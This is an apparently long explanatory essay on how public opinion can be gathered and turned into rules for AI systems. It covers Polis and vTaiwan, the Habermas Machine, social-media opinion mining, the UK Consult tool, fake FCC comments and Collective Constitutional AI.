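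Discussion may not improve decisions, either. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on citizens' assemblies, which has found that discussion can make decisions better or worse and bring opinions closer together or push them further apart. In the simulations of *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections* (2023), deliberation brought the ballots of majority and minority voters closer together, especially when voters heard from more people and more varied ones. But the simulated voters changed their opinions according to rules the researchers had written.

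### How Polis finds agreement

The best-known wiki-survey is Polis, an open-source program that governments, journalists and activists have used since 2012. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that an organiser writes a prompt and usually a few opening statements. Participants then vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time, and can add their own for others to vote on. They cannot reply to one another, which makes it harder to pick fights or drag the conversation off topic.

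Polis records each vote as +1, −1 or 0 in a table with a row for every participant and a column for every statement. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and leaves out anyone who voted fewer than seven times. It then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together, and divides the participants into two to five groups. The software doesn't use the text of the statements, so it works in any language.

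To find statements that unite these groups, Polis calculates a score called group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × …

It estimates each share as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), so a statement that nobody has voted on starts at one half. Suppose residents of the housing city fall into a group with 80% of the participants and another with 20%, and vote like this:

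| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick applicants should always come first | 95% | 40% | 84% | 0.38 |
| Nobody should wait more than ten years | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

A referendum would favour the statement about sick applicants, but Polis ranks the ten-year limit higher because both groups tend to accept it. This way of ranking protects minorities from being outvoted on everything. It also gives a fifth of the participants as much influence over the score as the other four fifths, which is harder to defend if that fifth are landlords protecting their rents. The formula treats all groups alike, so someone must still judge whether a group's objection deserves that much weight.

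Other scores would rank some statements differently. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) ranks answers by the lowest agreement in any group, and groups people by age, religion, party and similar traits instead of by their votes. Suppose one statement has 95% and 60% support in two groups, and another has 70% in both. Polis ranks the first higher (0.57 to 0.49), while the lowest-agreement rule ranks the second higher (70% to 60%). The Polis score also shrinks as groups are added. A statement with 70% support in every group scores 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, so a city could not set one pass mark for all its consultations.

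### From Uber to a taxi law in Taiwan

Taiwan's government has gone further than most in connecting Polis to lawmaking. After the Sunflower Movement, a protest that criticised paternalistic government, a minister asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, to help build a public consultation process called vTaiwan. It combined Polis with face-to-face meetings and sent the results to the officials drafting the law.

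Its most famous case began in July 2015, when vTaiwan asked whether the ride-hailing service UberX should follow the same laws as taxi companies. Over a month, 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements, according to *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng's independent analysis of the data. The organisers had invited taxi and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements to reach men and women in different regions.

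Polis divided the participants into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it, but both groups put safety first and wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. Agreement also depended heavily on wording. People in the anti-Uber group tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed such points. That seems right, since the participants found the acceptable wording themselves.

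Moats and Tseng write that the transport ministry revised several rules after the consultation, and Democracy Technologies describes the new regulations as "informed by" the consensus. But the conflict with Uber went on for years. Fortune (2016) reported that the cabinet announced plans in December 2016 to raise the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, and that Uber called this a rushed decision made without consultation. In 2019 the ministry told Uber to choose between being a car-rental firm and a taxi company, according to the Taipei Times (2019). Uber (2019) complained that officials had ignored 7,000 public comments on that rule.

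Uber now operates in Taiwan as a registered taxi fleet that does not charge less than the metered fare, according to Audrey Tang, the country's former digital minister. In return, taxis no longer have to be yellow and may charge more at busy times, and rural co-operatives can use the same law to run app-based services. This fits the fair competition that both groups wanted in 2015. But the ministry might have reached a similar settlement anyway, and Uber accepted one only after fines and an ultimatum.

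vTaiwan had handled about thirty issues by the time Participedia counted them, mostly to do with the digital economy. Then the government largely stopped using it. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, said that it had not played a part in any major decision since 2018, and that legislators did not take it seriously because nobody had to adopt its recommendations. Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, quotes him and says that this is what she had long feared. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, adds that the process demanded a lot of time and favoured educated people who were comfortable with technology. By 2025 volunteers were running vTaiwan without direct government support, according to People Powered, which promotes public participation.

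The volunteers have since held a consultation on AI regulation, in which Polis identified five opinion groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how they now follow the online stage with a workshop. Participants vote on the most divisive statements, hear from people in different opinion groups and vote again. This lets them exchange reasons, which Polis does not. However, some people at the workshop had not voted online, so the second vote is weak evidence of whether the online participants would have changed their minds.

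Taiwan's government tried random selection. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 phone numbers and placed about 450 of the people who replied in small online discussions about fraudulent advertising, much of it made with AI. In July parliament passed a law that requires large platforms to verify their advertisers. Fraud is an easier subject than housing because almost everyone agrees it should be reduced.

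### A machine that drafts the common ground

Polis can find a statement that everyone accepts only if somebody has written it. Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained an AI to write one. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. A group of about five people uses it like this:

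1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts.
3. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
4. The system uses the critiques to draft new statements, which the participants rank again.
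5. They choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The second step is a small virtual democracy, but people see and judge the result within minutes. The voting rule also ignores near-identical drafts, so it avoids the paraphrase problem that affects chatbot training.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups wrote a statement to compete with the machine's and could earn a bonus if the others liked it best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. People like longer statements, and the machine's were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human writers received some instruction but were not professional mediators, so the result does not show that the machine could replace one.

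The researchers also measured how far each group agreed, by subtracting the share of members on one side of an issue from the share on the other. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves this figure by 40 points, so the average gain equals roughly one person changing sides in every five groups. When other participants only read one another's opinions, agreement did not change. It also rose after the rounds that a human writer had won, which suggests that a good joint statement helps, whoever writes it.

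A mediator can also produce agreement by wearing down the minority. To check for this, the team compared the wording of the statements with the original opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the participants on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's.

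In the spring of 2023 the team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Opinion showed some sign of having shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts.

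None of this shows that people ended up with better opinions. They heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on a statement based on false information. A housing AI would also need more definite instructions than most of these statements give. Residents might all endorse giving priority to the sick while respecting those who have waited, but the city would still not know how much weight to give illness and waiting time. Perhaps a group could finish by agreeing on a number or a fixed limit, but the experiments did not ask anyone to do that.

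### When agreement is too easy

Any method that rewards agreement will favour statements nobody objects to, and many of those are bland. In early 2025 Warren County in Kentucky used Polis to ask people in and around Bowling Green what they wanted for the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people voted on about 4,000 ideas, and more than 2,000 of these won at least 80% agreement. A county that cannot afford 2,000 projects learns little from this about which to drop. Small and colleagues concede that Polis is poorly suited to ranking priorities, and they have considered letting participants mark the statements that matter most to them.

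Widely shared statements can still be useful. Few people disputed that Uber drivers should carry insurance, but the demand was specific enough to become a rule. In the housing example, nearly everyone might agree that the AI must ignore ethnic origin and that no family with a newborn should sleep in a car. These could be fixed limits on the AI, and a vote could then set the weights within them. Consensus would be a poor way to choose the weights, because giving one household more points means another loses its place.

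For questions like that, it may be better to preserve the disagreement. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish and colleagues look for a short list of statements that represents a population's views proportionally. They start from a condition in voting theory called justified representation. If 100 residents get a list of five statements, each statement stands for 20 people. Whenever 20 or more residents all approve of some statement, at least one of them must approve of something on the list. A simple majority vote can violate this, because 51 residents who think alike could fill all five places.

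The method uses a language model to predict how much each resident would like a statement she has never seen, and to write new statements that suit a given set of people. It first looks for the statement that would best satisfy some group of 20, assigns it to them and sets them aside. It then does the same for the remaining 80, and continues until everyone has a statement. Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting list is representative compared with every statement anyone could have written, even ones nobody thought of. With Polis, by contrast, a group can't vote for its view unless a participant has put that view into words.

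The proof assumes that the language model predicts and writes perfectly, which no model does. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), reports that the original method produced five statements that faithfully represent Americans' views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. These statements summarized opinion, and nobody had to live by them. They conflict, so together they are not an instruction, but they would make a good ballot because at least some members of every large group could support one of the options.

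### Who runs the discussion, and who turns up

Organisers can influence the result before anyone votes. Moats and Tseng point out that vTaiwan's question about Uber invited a yes-or-no answer, which made two opposing camps more likely. A moderator wrote the first ten statements and later deleted or reworded many others. Some of the deleted statements accused the government of failing to enforce its own laws. A shorter version of this accusation, probably written by the moderator, remained. It added that citizens should not have to give their opinions on the matter, and it received more "disagree" votes than any other statement.

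Moats and Tseng suspect that the software also influenced the discussion by showing people two camps and so encouraging them to join one. The software sorted participants into four opinion groups at first, three by the second day and two by the third. Some statements had already called for an end to Uber's business by the second day, but the discussion seems to have become a general argument for and against the company slightly after the split into two groups. They cannot rule out that this split was already forming before the software showed it. Their map shows a continuous spread of opinion with no clear gap, but it leaves out "disagree" votes, so it probably understates the division. The effect would matter for a governing AI, because group-aware consensus depends on where the software draws the boundaries between groups.

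Small and colleagues admit that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators". A city could reduce that reliance by publishing every deleted statement and the reason for deleting it, and by letting several groups with opposing interests write the prompt together. It could also release the votes, as vTaiwan's partners did for Moats and Tseng, so that outsiders can check whether grouping the voters differently would change the result. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) considers using language models to help run and summarise these conversations. That would save work, but residents would then have to trust the model as well as the moderators. They would also have to trust the Habermas Machine, whose predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Pollsters choose their questions with much less scrutiny, so these concerns are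 no reason to prefer a poll.

Some critics think that a machine should not mediate between citizens at all. A post in Communications of the ACM, *Computation and Deliberation*, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. Tessler and colleagues agree that people who write to a machine miss the chance to get to know one another. In the housing city, a homeowner may accept a rule that disadvantages her after meeting the man who waited eleven years, but may not after reading a well-written paragraph.

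The last difficulty is turnout. Fewer than 2,000 people joined the Uber consultation in a country of 23 million, and only about 100 of them wrote statements. Open invitations attract people with time, confidence and strong views. Even a popular platform can lose public interest if taking part changes nothing. Noveck reports that Madrid's website for citizens' proposals gained almost half a million users, but only one of their 28,000 proposals became policy, and sign-ups then fell sharply.

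Drawing participants by lot makes a small group more representative, and paying them helps people who otherwise could not take part. But the better the discussion works, the less the participants will resemble other residents, because they have heard things the others have not. If 200 people spend three weekends on the housing rules and come to favour a ten-year limit, the rest of the city may find the idea baffling. The city could ask those 200 people to write two or three complete sets of rules, explaining the reasons for each set and its likely effect on each kind of household, and then let all residents vote on the sets.

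## Can an AI learn what people expect from what they post and write?

Votes, polls and discussions miss the residents who don't take part. Some of them still write about housing, in posts to friends or emails to the council, and they choose their own subjects. Rahwan suggests that a society could sometimes measure its values from such material instead of running a polling campaign. For example, automated sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative, could measure how people on social media react to different moral violations by AI systems. He grants that the method has limits but thinks it could help track changes in public attitudes.

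### What software can read in a post

Suppose a mother in the housing city writes: "Two years with the kids in one room and we've lost out again. Gutted. But she's on dialysis, so fair enough." The software first has to recognise that this is about the city's flats, although the post mentions neither flats nor the AI. It can then classify the post in several ways:

| What the software looks for | Result |
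|---|---|
| Topic | Who gets a council flat |
| Sentiment (the tone) | Negative |
| Stance (for or against a given position) | For putting medical need first |
| Moral language | "Fair" |

Sentiment analysis alone would count this as a complaint about the AI, even though the mother accepts the decision. Her tone comes from what she wanted for her family, and she gives her moral judgement only in the last sentence.

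Stance detection is closer to what the city needs, but somebody has to choose the positions in advance. For example, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a study of social media feeds, scores opinions on immigration from 1 (decrease it greatly) to 5 (increase it greatly), and gives no score if the topic doesn't apply. A resident whose objection isn't on the city's list would get no score either. Even a correct stance doesn't show how many years of waiting the mother thinks a medical emergency is worth.

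The last step is to combine the posts. The software can give more weight to groups that post less, as pollsters do with groups that rarely answer polls. But pollsters can ask respondents their age and income, while the software usually has to estimate them from a profile.

### How well posts match polls

Researchers have compared totals from Twitter with poll results since at least 2010 and have struggled to link the two. A more direct test is to compare what the same people post and what they tell a pollster. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues did this in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021) for 1,129 Americans who had given their Twitter names in a survey. The topics were Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines. Five of the researchers labelled the tweets, so the study tests how much a careful human reader can learn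 from a post. Developers usually train and test their software on such labels.

The readers almost always recognised people who opposed Trump or supported masks, for instance, but they almost never identified anyone whose survey answers were neutral. On vaccines, 44% of respondents were neutral. Joseph and colleagues suspect that people tweet once they have made up their minds, whereas a survey also reaches them while they are still deciding. A city that relied on posts would therefore think its residents were more divided and more certain than they are.

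Among people who had taken a side in the survey and whose tweets seemed to favour masks or vaccines, around 30% had opposed them in the survey. That share would probably be lower in an ordinary sample, because the researchers had picked similar numbers from each side. Some people had also changed their minds between the survey and the tweet. Even so, two survey answers from the same person agreed far more often than a survey answer and a tweet the same length of time apart. Where tweets and survey answers conflicted, the tweets consistently looked more liberal, so the errors would not cancel out in a larger sample.

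Lockdowns were the hardest topic. Many parents tweeted that teaching their children at home had exhausted them, but many of them still supported lockdowns as a health measure. The mother in the housing city would cause the same confusion. People probably often complain about rules they accept wherever a policy places real burdens on them.

Language models may be better at this. In *PoSSUM*, Cerina (2025) used one to estimate how users of X (formerly Twitter) would vote in the 2024 US presidential election. His program searched for recent posts about the candidates and about trending topics, the latter to find people who care less about politics. It discarded accounts that did not seem to belong to a person in the United States. The model, an early version of GPT-4o, then read each user's profile and posts and chose the most likely age, sex, income, past vote and current preference. It had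 to choose even when it was largely guessing. Finally, a statistical model adjusted the results to match the population.

The last poll, based on about 1,050 users, picked the right winner in 50 of 51 contests, though repeating the winners of 2020 would have got 45 right. Its estimate of the gap between the two main candidates was typically off by about 7 percentage points, but by only about 3 in the closest states. In the states it shared with each pollster, its error was 1.1 points smaller than YouGov's and 2.2 points larger than AtlasIntel's. So it was roughly as good as an ordinary poll, but it missed an important change. Other polls found that Hispanic voters had moved about 19 points towards the Republicans since 2020, while this one found a move of about one point.

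This test was also easier than the one a housing AI would face. Past votes are a strong clue to future ones, and researchers can check their predictions against the official election result. A housing AI would have no official result against which to check its estimate of how many years of waiting should count as much as a child's need for a bedroom.

Rahwan's hope of tracking attitudes over time has little support so far. Cerina compared his five polls with changes in other polls during the campaign, but the result was inconclusive, partly because five polls are too few. Joseph and colleagues concluded that Twitter may be a bad place to look for changes in individual opinions, since people don't post their doubts.

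### The loudest residents

Most people write nothing on a given subject. Of the 15,160 Twitter accounts that Joseph and colleagues collected, only 52% had ever posted a tweet. Just 1,338, about 9%, had tweeted about vaccines in their data, even during a pandemic. A city's housing formula would surely attract fewer. Other people write often. In the same data, 3,323 of the account holders posted almost 486,000 tweets about Trump, an average of 146 each. If software counts posts, 20 landlords who post 50 times each will outweigh 900 tenants who post once. Counting each account once would fix that, unless the landlords had opened extra accounts.

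Platforms make this worse by showing people the posts that attract the most reactions. *Dream machine* (2026), a polemical essay on AI and creative work, claims that social media rewards outrage, so a loud minority dominates online talk about AI. It contrasts the angry posts with surveys in 26 countries, where 55% of people thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. But the surveys asked about AI products in general, while many of the angry posts came from artists and writers who feared for their work. A small group can be loud because it has the most to lose, so a city that gave loud groups less weight might miss the complaints it most needed to hear.

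People also adapt what they write to their audience. In *Silence and Noise* (2026), a survey of social media users, participants on average agreed that their public opinions differed from their private ones and that they felt inclined to conform. About 29% said they exaggerated their true opinions. Weighting by age or income can't correct for conformity or exaggeration.

### Broad listening in Japan

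As well as collecting posts that people wrote for other readers, a politician can ask for comments and have an AI organise them. In Japan this is called "broad listening", and its best-known advocate is Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science fiction writer who ran for governor of Tokyo as an independent in 2024.

Anno invited the public to help write his programme. An avatar called "AI Anno" took questions and suggestions around the clock on YouTube, and older people could telephone a clone of his voice, according to a talk by Tang published on SayIt. The campaign also accepted "pull requests", or proposed edits to a shared document. It received more than 100 in 15 days and adopted about 85, according to notes about one of Anno's talks on the personal site morshoto. Anno describes the process as a repeating cycle: a team collects and maps opinions, works with people to turn them into usable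 proposals, and publishes the result.

An adopted edit can replace a policy or correct a typing error, so the number of adopted edits doesn't measure how far the public changed the programme. Anno's team also decided which edits to accept, though they had good reason to choose well because voters would judge the outcome. Anno won about 2.3% of the vote, and the winner, Yuriko Koike, brought him in to run a consultation on Tokyo's future until 2050, Tang reports. Anno founded a party, Team Mirai, in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house that year with 2.6% of the vote, according to Cliffipedia's *Team Mirai*. Tang reports that the party now has 11 seats in the lower house and that other large parties have taken up broad listening.

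The software behind such projects usually uses a language model to split each comment into separate opinions. It then places opinions with similar meanings close together on a map, groups them and writes a label for each group. Developers' notes in *Regular Hearing AI Development* mention 61 reports for Team Mirai and discuss how to fit a map of 30,000 items on a phone screen.

These maps look like the ones Polis produces, but they group comments by content, whereas Polis groups people by how they vote. A large cluster about overcrowding shows that many comments mention it, but the people who didn't mention it may agree, disagree or have no view. The map is better for finding concerns that nobody in the housing office had thought of. If several residents wrote that the formula doesn't account for women fleeing violent partners, the city could ask about this in its next poll or vote.

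### When an AI reads a public consultation

Governments already ask for written opinions when they plan a new law or policy. The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials read the responses and record which themes each one mentions. The Incubator for AI, a government unit, built a tool called Consult to do most of this work. It suggests a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model labels each response with the themes it mentions.

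The unit measures the tool's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two ratios:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the tool's themes that a human reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. Suppose a reviewer finds two themes in a response, "medical need" and "fear of eviction", and Consult finds only the first. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 score is 0.67.

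Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test of Consult on a consultation about disability and health benefits. Reviewers checked almost 88,000 answers and left the themes Consult had assigned unchanged 73% of the time. The average F1 score was 0.82 between Consult and the reviewers, compared with 0.71 between two reviewers. The differences moved common themes by only half a place in the ranking on average. Consult performed equally well on answers from people with and without disabilities.

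The unit concludes that Consult is at least as consistent as people, but the test somewhat favored Consult. Reviewers saw its answer before giving their own and typically spent 19 seconds on each response, so automation bias may have raised its score. The two scores also come from different stages of the test, and experts gave further feedback on the themes between those stages. In a separate set of responses sent through a campaign website, Consult scored only 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers in the first stage, when the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the second stage, it scored about 0.86 against a single reviewer. A jump that large suggests that the review conditions strongly affect the scores.

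A blind test, in which reviewers don't see the machine's answer first, would be more convincing. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute have tested a similar tool both blind and with the machine's answers shown first.

The savings are much clearer. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses for a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. It also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and they differ less (0.79 and 0.82 for Consult, 0.74 between the groups).

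Officials who rely on theme counts can overlook a serious objection that few people raise. When the disability evaluation compared rankings, it left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, because rare themes should matter less to the overall picture. That is reasonable for a summary of opinion, but if 3% of respondents in the housing city point out that the formula breaks the law, their small number doesn't make them wrong. Consult's dashboard lets officials read the original responses, but that helps only if they do. In the water review, the team also read the responses from "stakeholders" in detail, and members of the public might fairly ask why theirs did not get the same attention.

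From July to September 2026, Canada's government asked for views on AI transparency, including how people should learn that they are dealing with an AI system. In *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada told participants in advance that AI tools might process their responses, depending on how many arrived, and promised a report on what the government had heard. This notice lets people decide whether to take part, but they can't check from a summary whether the AI interpreted their responses correctly. A government could show each person which themes the AI had assigned to their response and let them correct any errors.

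### Eighteen million fake comments

Even an AI that reads every comment correctly will mislead a government if the comments are fake. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission planned to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery (Arbel, 2021). The commission received a record 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million of them were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

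A group of broadband companies and trade associations paid $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fakes. Its contractors were supposed to attract supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but they made up responses instead and signed them with the names of real people who had not agreed. The attorney general did not find evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules under false names. Another 1.6 million fakes supporting the rules came from an unknown source.

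The commission repealed the rules in 2017. In 2021, three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties, and in 2023 three more companies agreed to pay about $600,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

Schneier on Security's *AIs and Fake Comments* (2021) argues that investigators detected this fraud because it was fairly crude, and that AI would let people write convincing comments in bulk. Language models have become much better since then. A landlords' association could now have one write 10,000 letters to the housing city, each with its own spelling mistakes and family history. Consult would sort the fake letters into themes just as it sorts real ones.

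Agencies can block automated submissions and require advocacy groups to get people's consent before using their names, as the attorney general recommended. The city in the housing example could also require each comment to include one of the single-use codes it sends out for polls. That would limit each resident to one comment, but exclude people who don't trust the city with their names.

A simpler protection is to stop treating the number of comments as a measure of support. Officials should consider an argument once, whether it appears in one letter or 10,000, and survey a representative sample of residents to find out how many agree. Faking comments would then achieve much less, although enough fake comments could still make the real ones hard to find.

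### People who never agreed to be asked

People who answer a consultation know they are addressing the government, but the X users whose votes Cerina estimated never answered a question. He calls the method "unobtrusive" and presents this as a strength. Joseph and colleagues studied only people who had volunteered their Twitter names. They did not show the tweets to outside labellers, because they were not confident they could anonymise the tweets.

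The mother who wrote about losing the flat was talking to her friends. If the city's AI counts her post as support for putting medical need first, it uses a remark she made while upset to help set a rule for everyone, including her. She might well have answered a direct question differently. Anyone could read the post, but that doesn't mean she agreed to that use. In the housing city, the AI would also have power over her, since it will score her application again next month.

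Some people stop writing, or even reading, about a subject when they think the state is watching. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the June 2013 news of mass surveillance by the US government. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause, but the drop is consistent with people fearing attention. If tenants react the same way, closer monitoring by the housing AI will turn up fewer complaints, and officials may mistake the silence for approval.

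A government can also monitor discontent to contain it. China's authorities have long tracked online opinion. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors mostly deleted posts that might bring people together to act, but left even harsh criticism of the government online. Officials can then learn what people are angry about while making it harder for them to organise. An AI that gave early warning of anger like that of the Boston parents could help a city correct a bad rule or quietly satisfy the angriest families before the others noticed.

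A city could avoid these dangers by inviting residents to submit written opinions and leaving their private conversations alone. It could tell residents how it uses AI to read what they submit, and have an independent body remove names before the housing office sees the comments. The city would miss the remarks people make when they think no official is listening, which are sometimes the most honest ones.

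## How do public answers become rules that an AI follows?

Suppose most residents of the housing city think nobody should wait more than ten years for a flat. The AI will keep allocating flats as before until someone encodes this answer in a form that controls its decisions.

The city could build the public's answers into a numerical objective, a quantity that the AI tries to maximize. The housing score is a simple example. Engineers would change a weight or add a limit, and anyone with the applicants' data could recalculate the result. But a formula covers only the factors that someone thought to include.

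The city could also write the answer as a principle and train or instruct an AI to follow it. Developers call a set of such principles an AI constitution. A language model can apply a principle to cases its authors never imagined, but it may interpret the words differently than the residents did.

### How Constitutional AI trains a model

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, developed a training method called Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues described in 2022. It works roughly like this:

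1. A language model answers a prompt that invites harmful advice. A landlord might ask how to get rid of a tenant quickly, and the model might suggest changing the locks.
2. The model criticises its own answer in the light of a principle, such as not encouraging unlawful acts, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
3. The retrained model writes two answers to another prompt, and an AI picks the one that fits a principle better.
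4. Developers train a reward model on many such choices and use its scores to train the language model, as in RLHF, the usual method for chatbots.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the third step differs from RLHF because the AI replaces the human raters and uses the constitution as its reference. Anthropic still used human raters to teach its models to be helpful.

A written constitution also ends up as numbers, because the reward model turns its principles into scores. But nobody sets these numbers directly, so a citizen who reads the constitution can't look up how much weight privacy gets relative to honesty.

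### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit that runs the Global Dialogues, let members of the public write a constitution for an AI. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) and believe it produced the first language model trained on principles from a public consultation.

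A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a lot of people. The filter is reasonable for a chatbot, but a government could not use it for its own AI, because people who have never heard of generative AI would still live under that AI's decisions.

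Participants used a version of Polis, the program from the Uber consultation in Taiwan, and had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which is actually the number of votes per statement.)

The researchers then removed duplicates, insults and irrelevant or incomprehensible statements, which left 275. Where they could, they reworded statements instead of deleting them. But they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", because changing a chatbot's constitution doesn't give it a way to report a crime. For a governing AI, demands like this could be among the most important, and the city would need to pass them on to whoever could build the missing function.

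Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups and gave each statement a group-aware consensus score, the product of the two groups' levels of agreement. The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. A statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agrees (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.723), or if 95% of one group and 77% of the other do.

The researchers chose the 0.723 cutoff to get the same number of ideas as Anthropic's existing constitution, not because they had judged that much agreement to be enough. They had counted 95 separate ideas in the existing constitution, so they went down the public's list from the top until they had 95 there too. Matching the number made the two constitutions easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail. In the housing city's Polis consultation, 75% of each group supported the ten-year limit, which scored 0.56, so the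 city would have rejected it under this cutoff.

Next, three researchers merged statements that made similar points. Repeating an idea gives it extra influence in training, and Huang and colleagues did not want a principle to count for more just because several people had submitted it. Anthropic's own constitution does repeat itself, and uses the word "harmless" six times.

Finally, they reworded the statements as instructions for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the resulting 75 principles alongside the company's own 58. Some are fairly precise, such as those on privacy and on admitting uncertainty. Others are vaguer, such as choosing the response that is "least scary", has "the most good qualities" or shows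 "the least jealousy towards humans". Under one principle, the AI should answer "without filter", although many others restrict what it should say.

The researchers left such conflicts for the model to settle. Participants also did not vote on the finished list. They had cast an average of about 38 votes each, which covers at most one in seven of the 275 statements.

### How the public's model behaved

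The public's constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's. It emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. It also more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

To find out whether this mattered, Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same, including the training data and number of training steps. The two models were about equally capable. The public model answered 72.3% of questions correctly on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the Anthropic model.

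The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including age, disability, nationality and religion. The test's questions leave out the information needed to answer them, to show whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility.

Human raters also chatted with pairs of models and picked the responses they preferred. The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. The models were practically equal on helpfulness, at 6 and 8 points. On the other measure, the public's model scored 0 and Anthropic's 22, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The paper is inconsistent about what this measure is. It is labelled harmlessness in the text and "Harmfulness" in the results table, yet the text's conclusion is that people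 found Anthropic's version slightly more *helpful*.

The public's model did worse if a higher score means more harmless, as the description of the method suggests, but better if the table's label is correct. The difference is small either way, since a lead of 22 Elo points corresponds to winning about 53 comparisons out of 100.

In a test based on opinion surveys, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans of every political leaning than Anthropic's model was. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. The participants may well have wanted this. People can hold strong views on abortion or taxes and still expect a machine not to take sides, so an AI that copied their opinions would fail to meet their moral expectation of it.

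The public's model was more willing to answer questions that depend on evidence. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while Anthropic's version refused to answer. But two of the researchers had written such prompts to bring out differences between the models. The experiment did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

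*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes the results as a sign that more democratic training is possible. The results do show that a company can train a capable chatbot on the public's principles. The lower bias is weaker evidence of democracy, because Anthropic could have reduced bias without asking anyone. A test of public control would have to check whether the model did something specific that the public had asked for.

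### Choices the public did not make

Huang and colleagues are open about how many decisions they made themselves:

| Decision | What the researchers did | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Chose US adults familiar with generative AI | Other publics might want other principles |
| Which examples people see | Wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's principles | Early participants may have imitated them |
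| Which statements count | Deleted or reworded many | Demands that training can't meet disappear |
| How to combine votes | Multiplied agreement across opinion groups | A small group can block a popular statement |
| How many ideas to keep | Matched the 95 in Anthropic's constitution | A longer list would include more disputed ideas |
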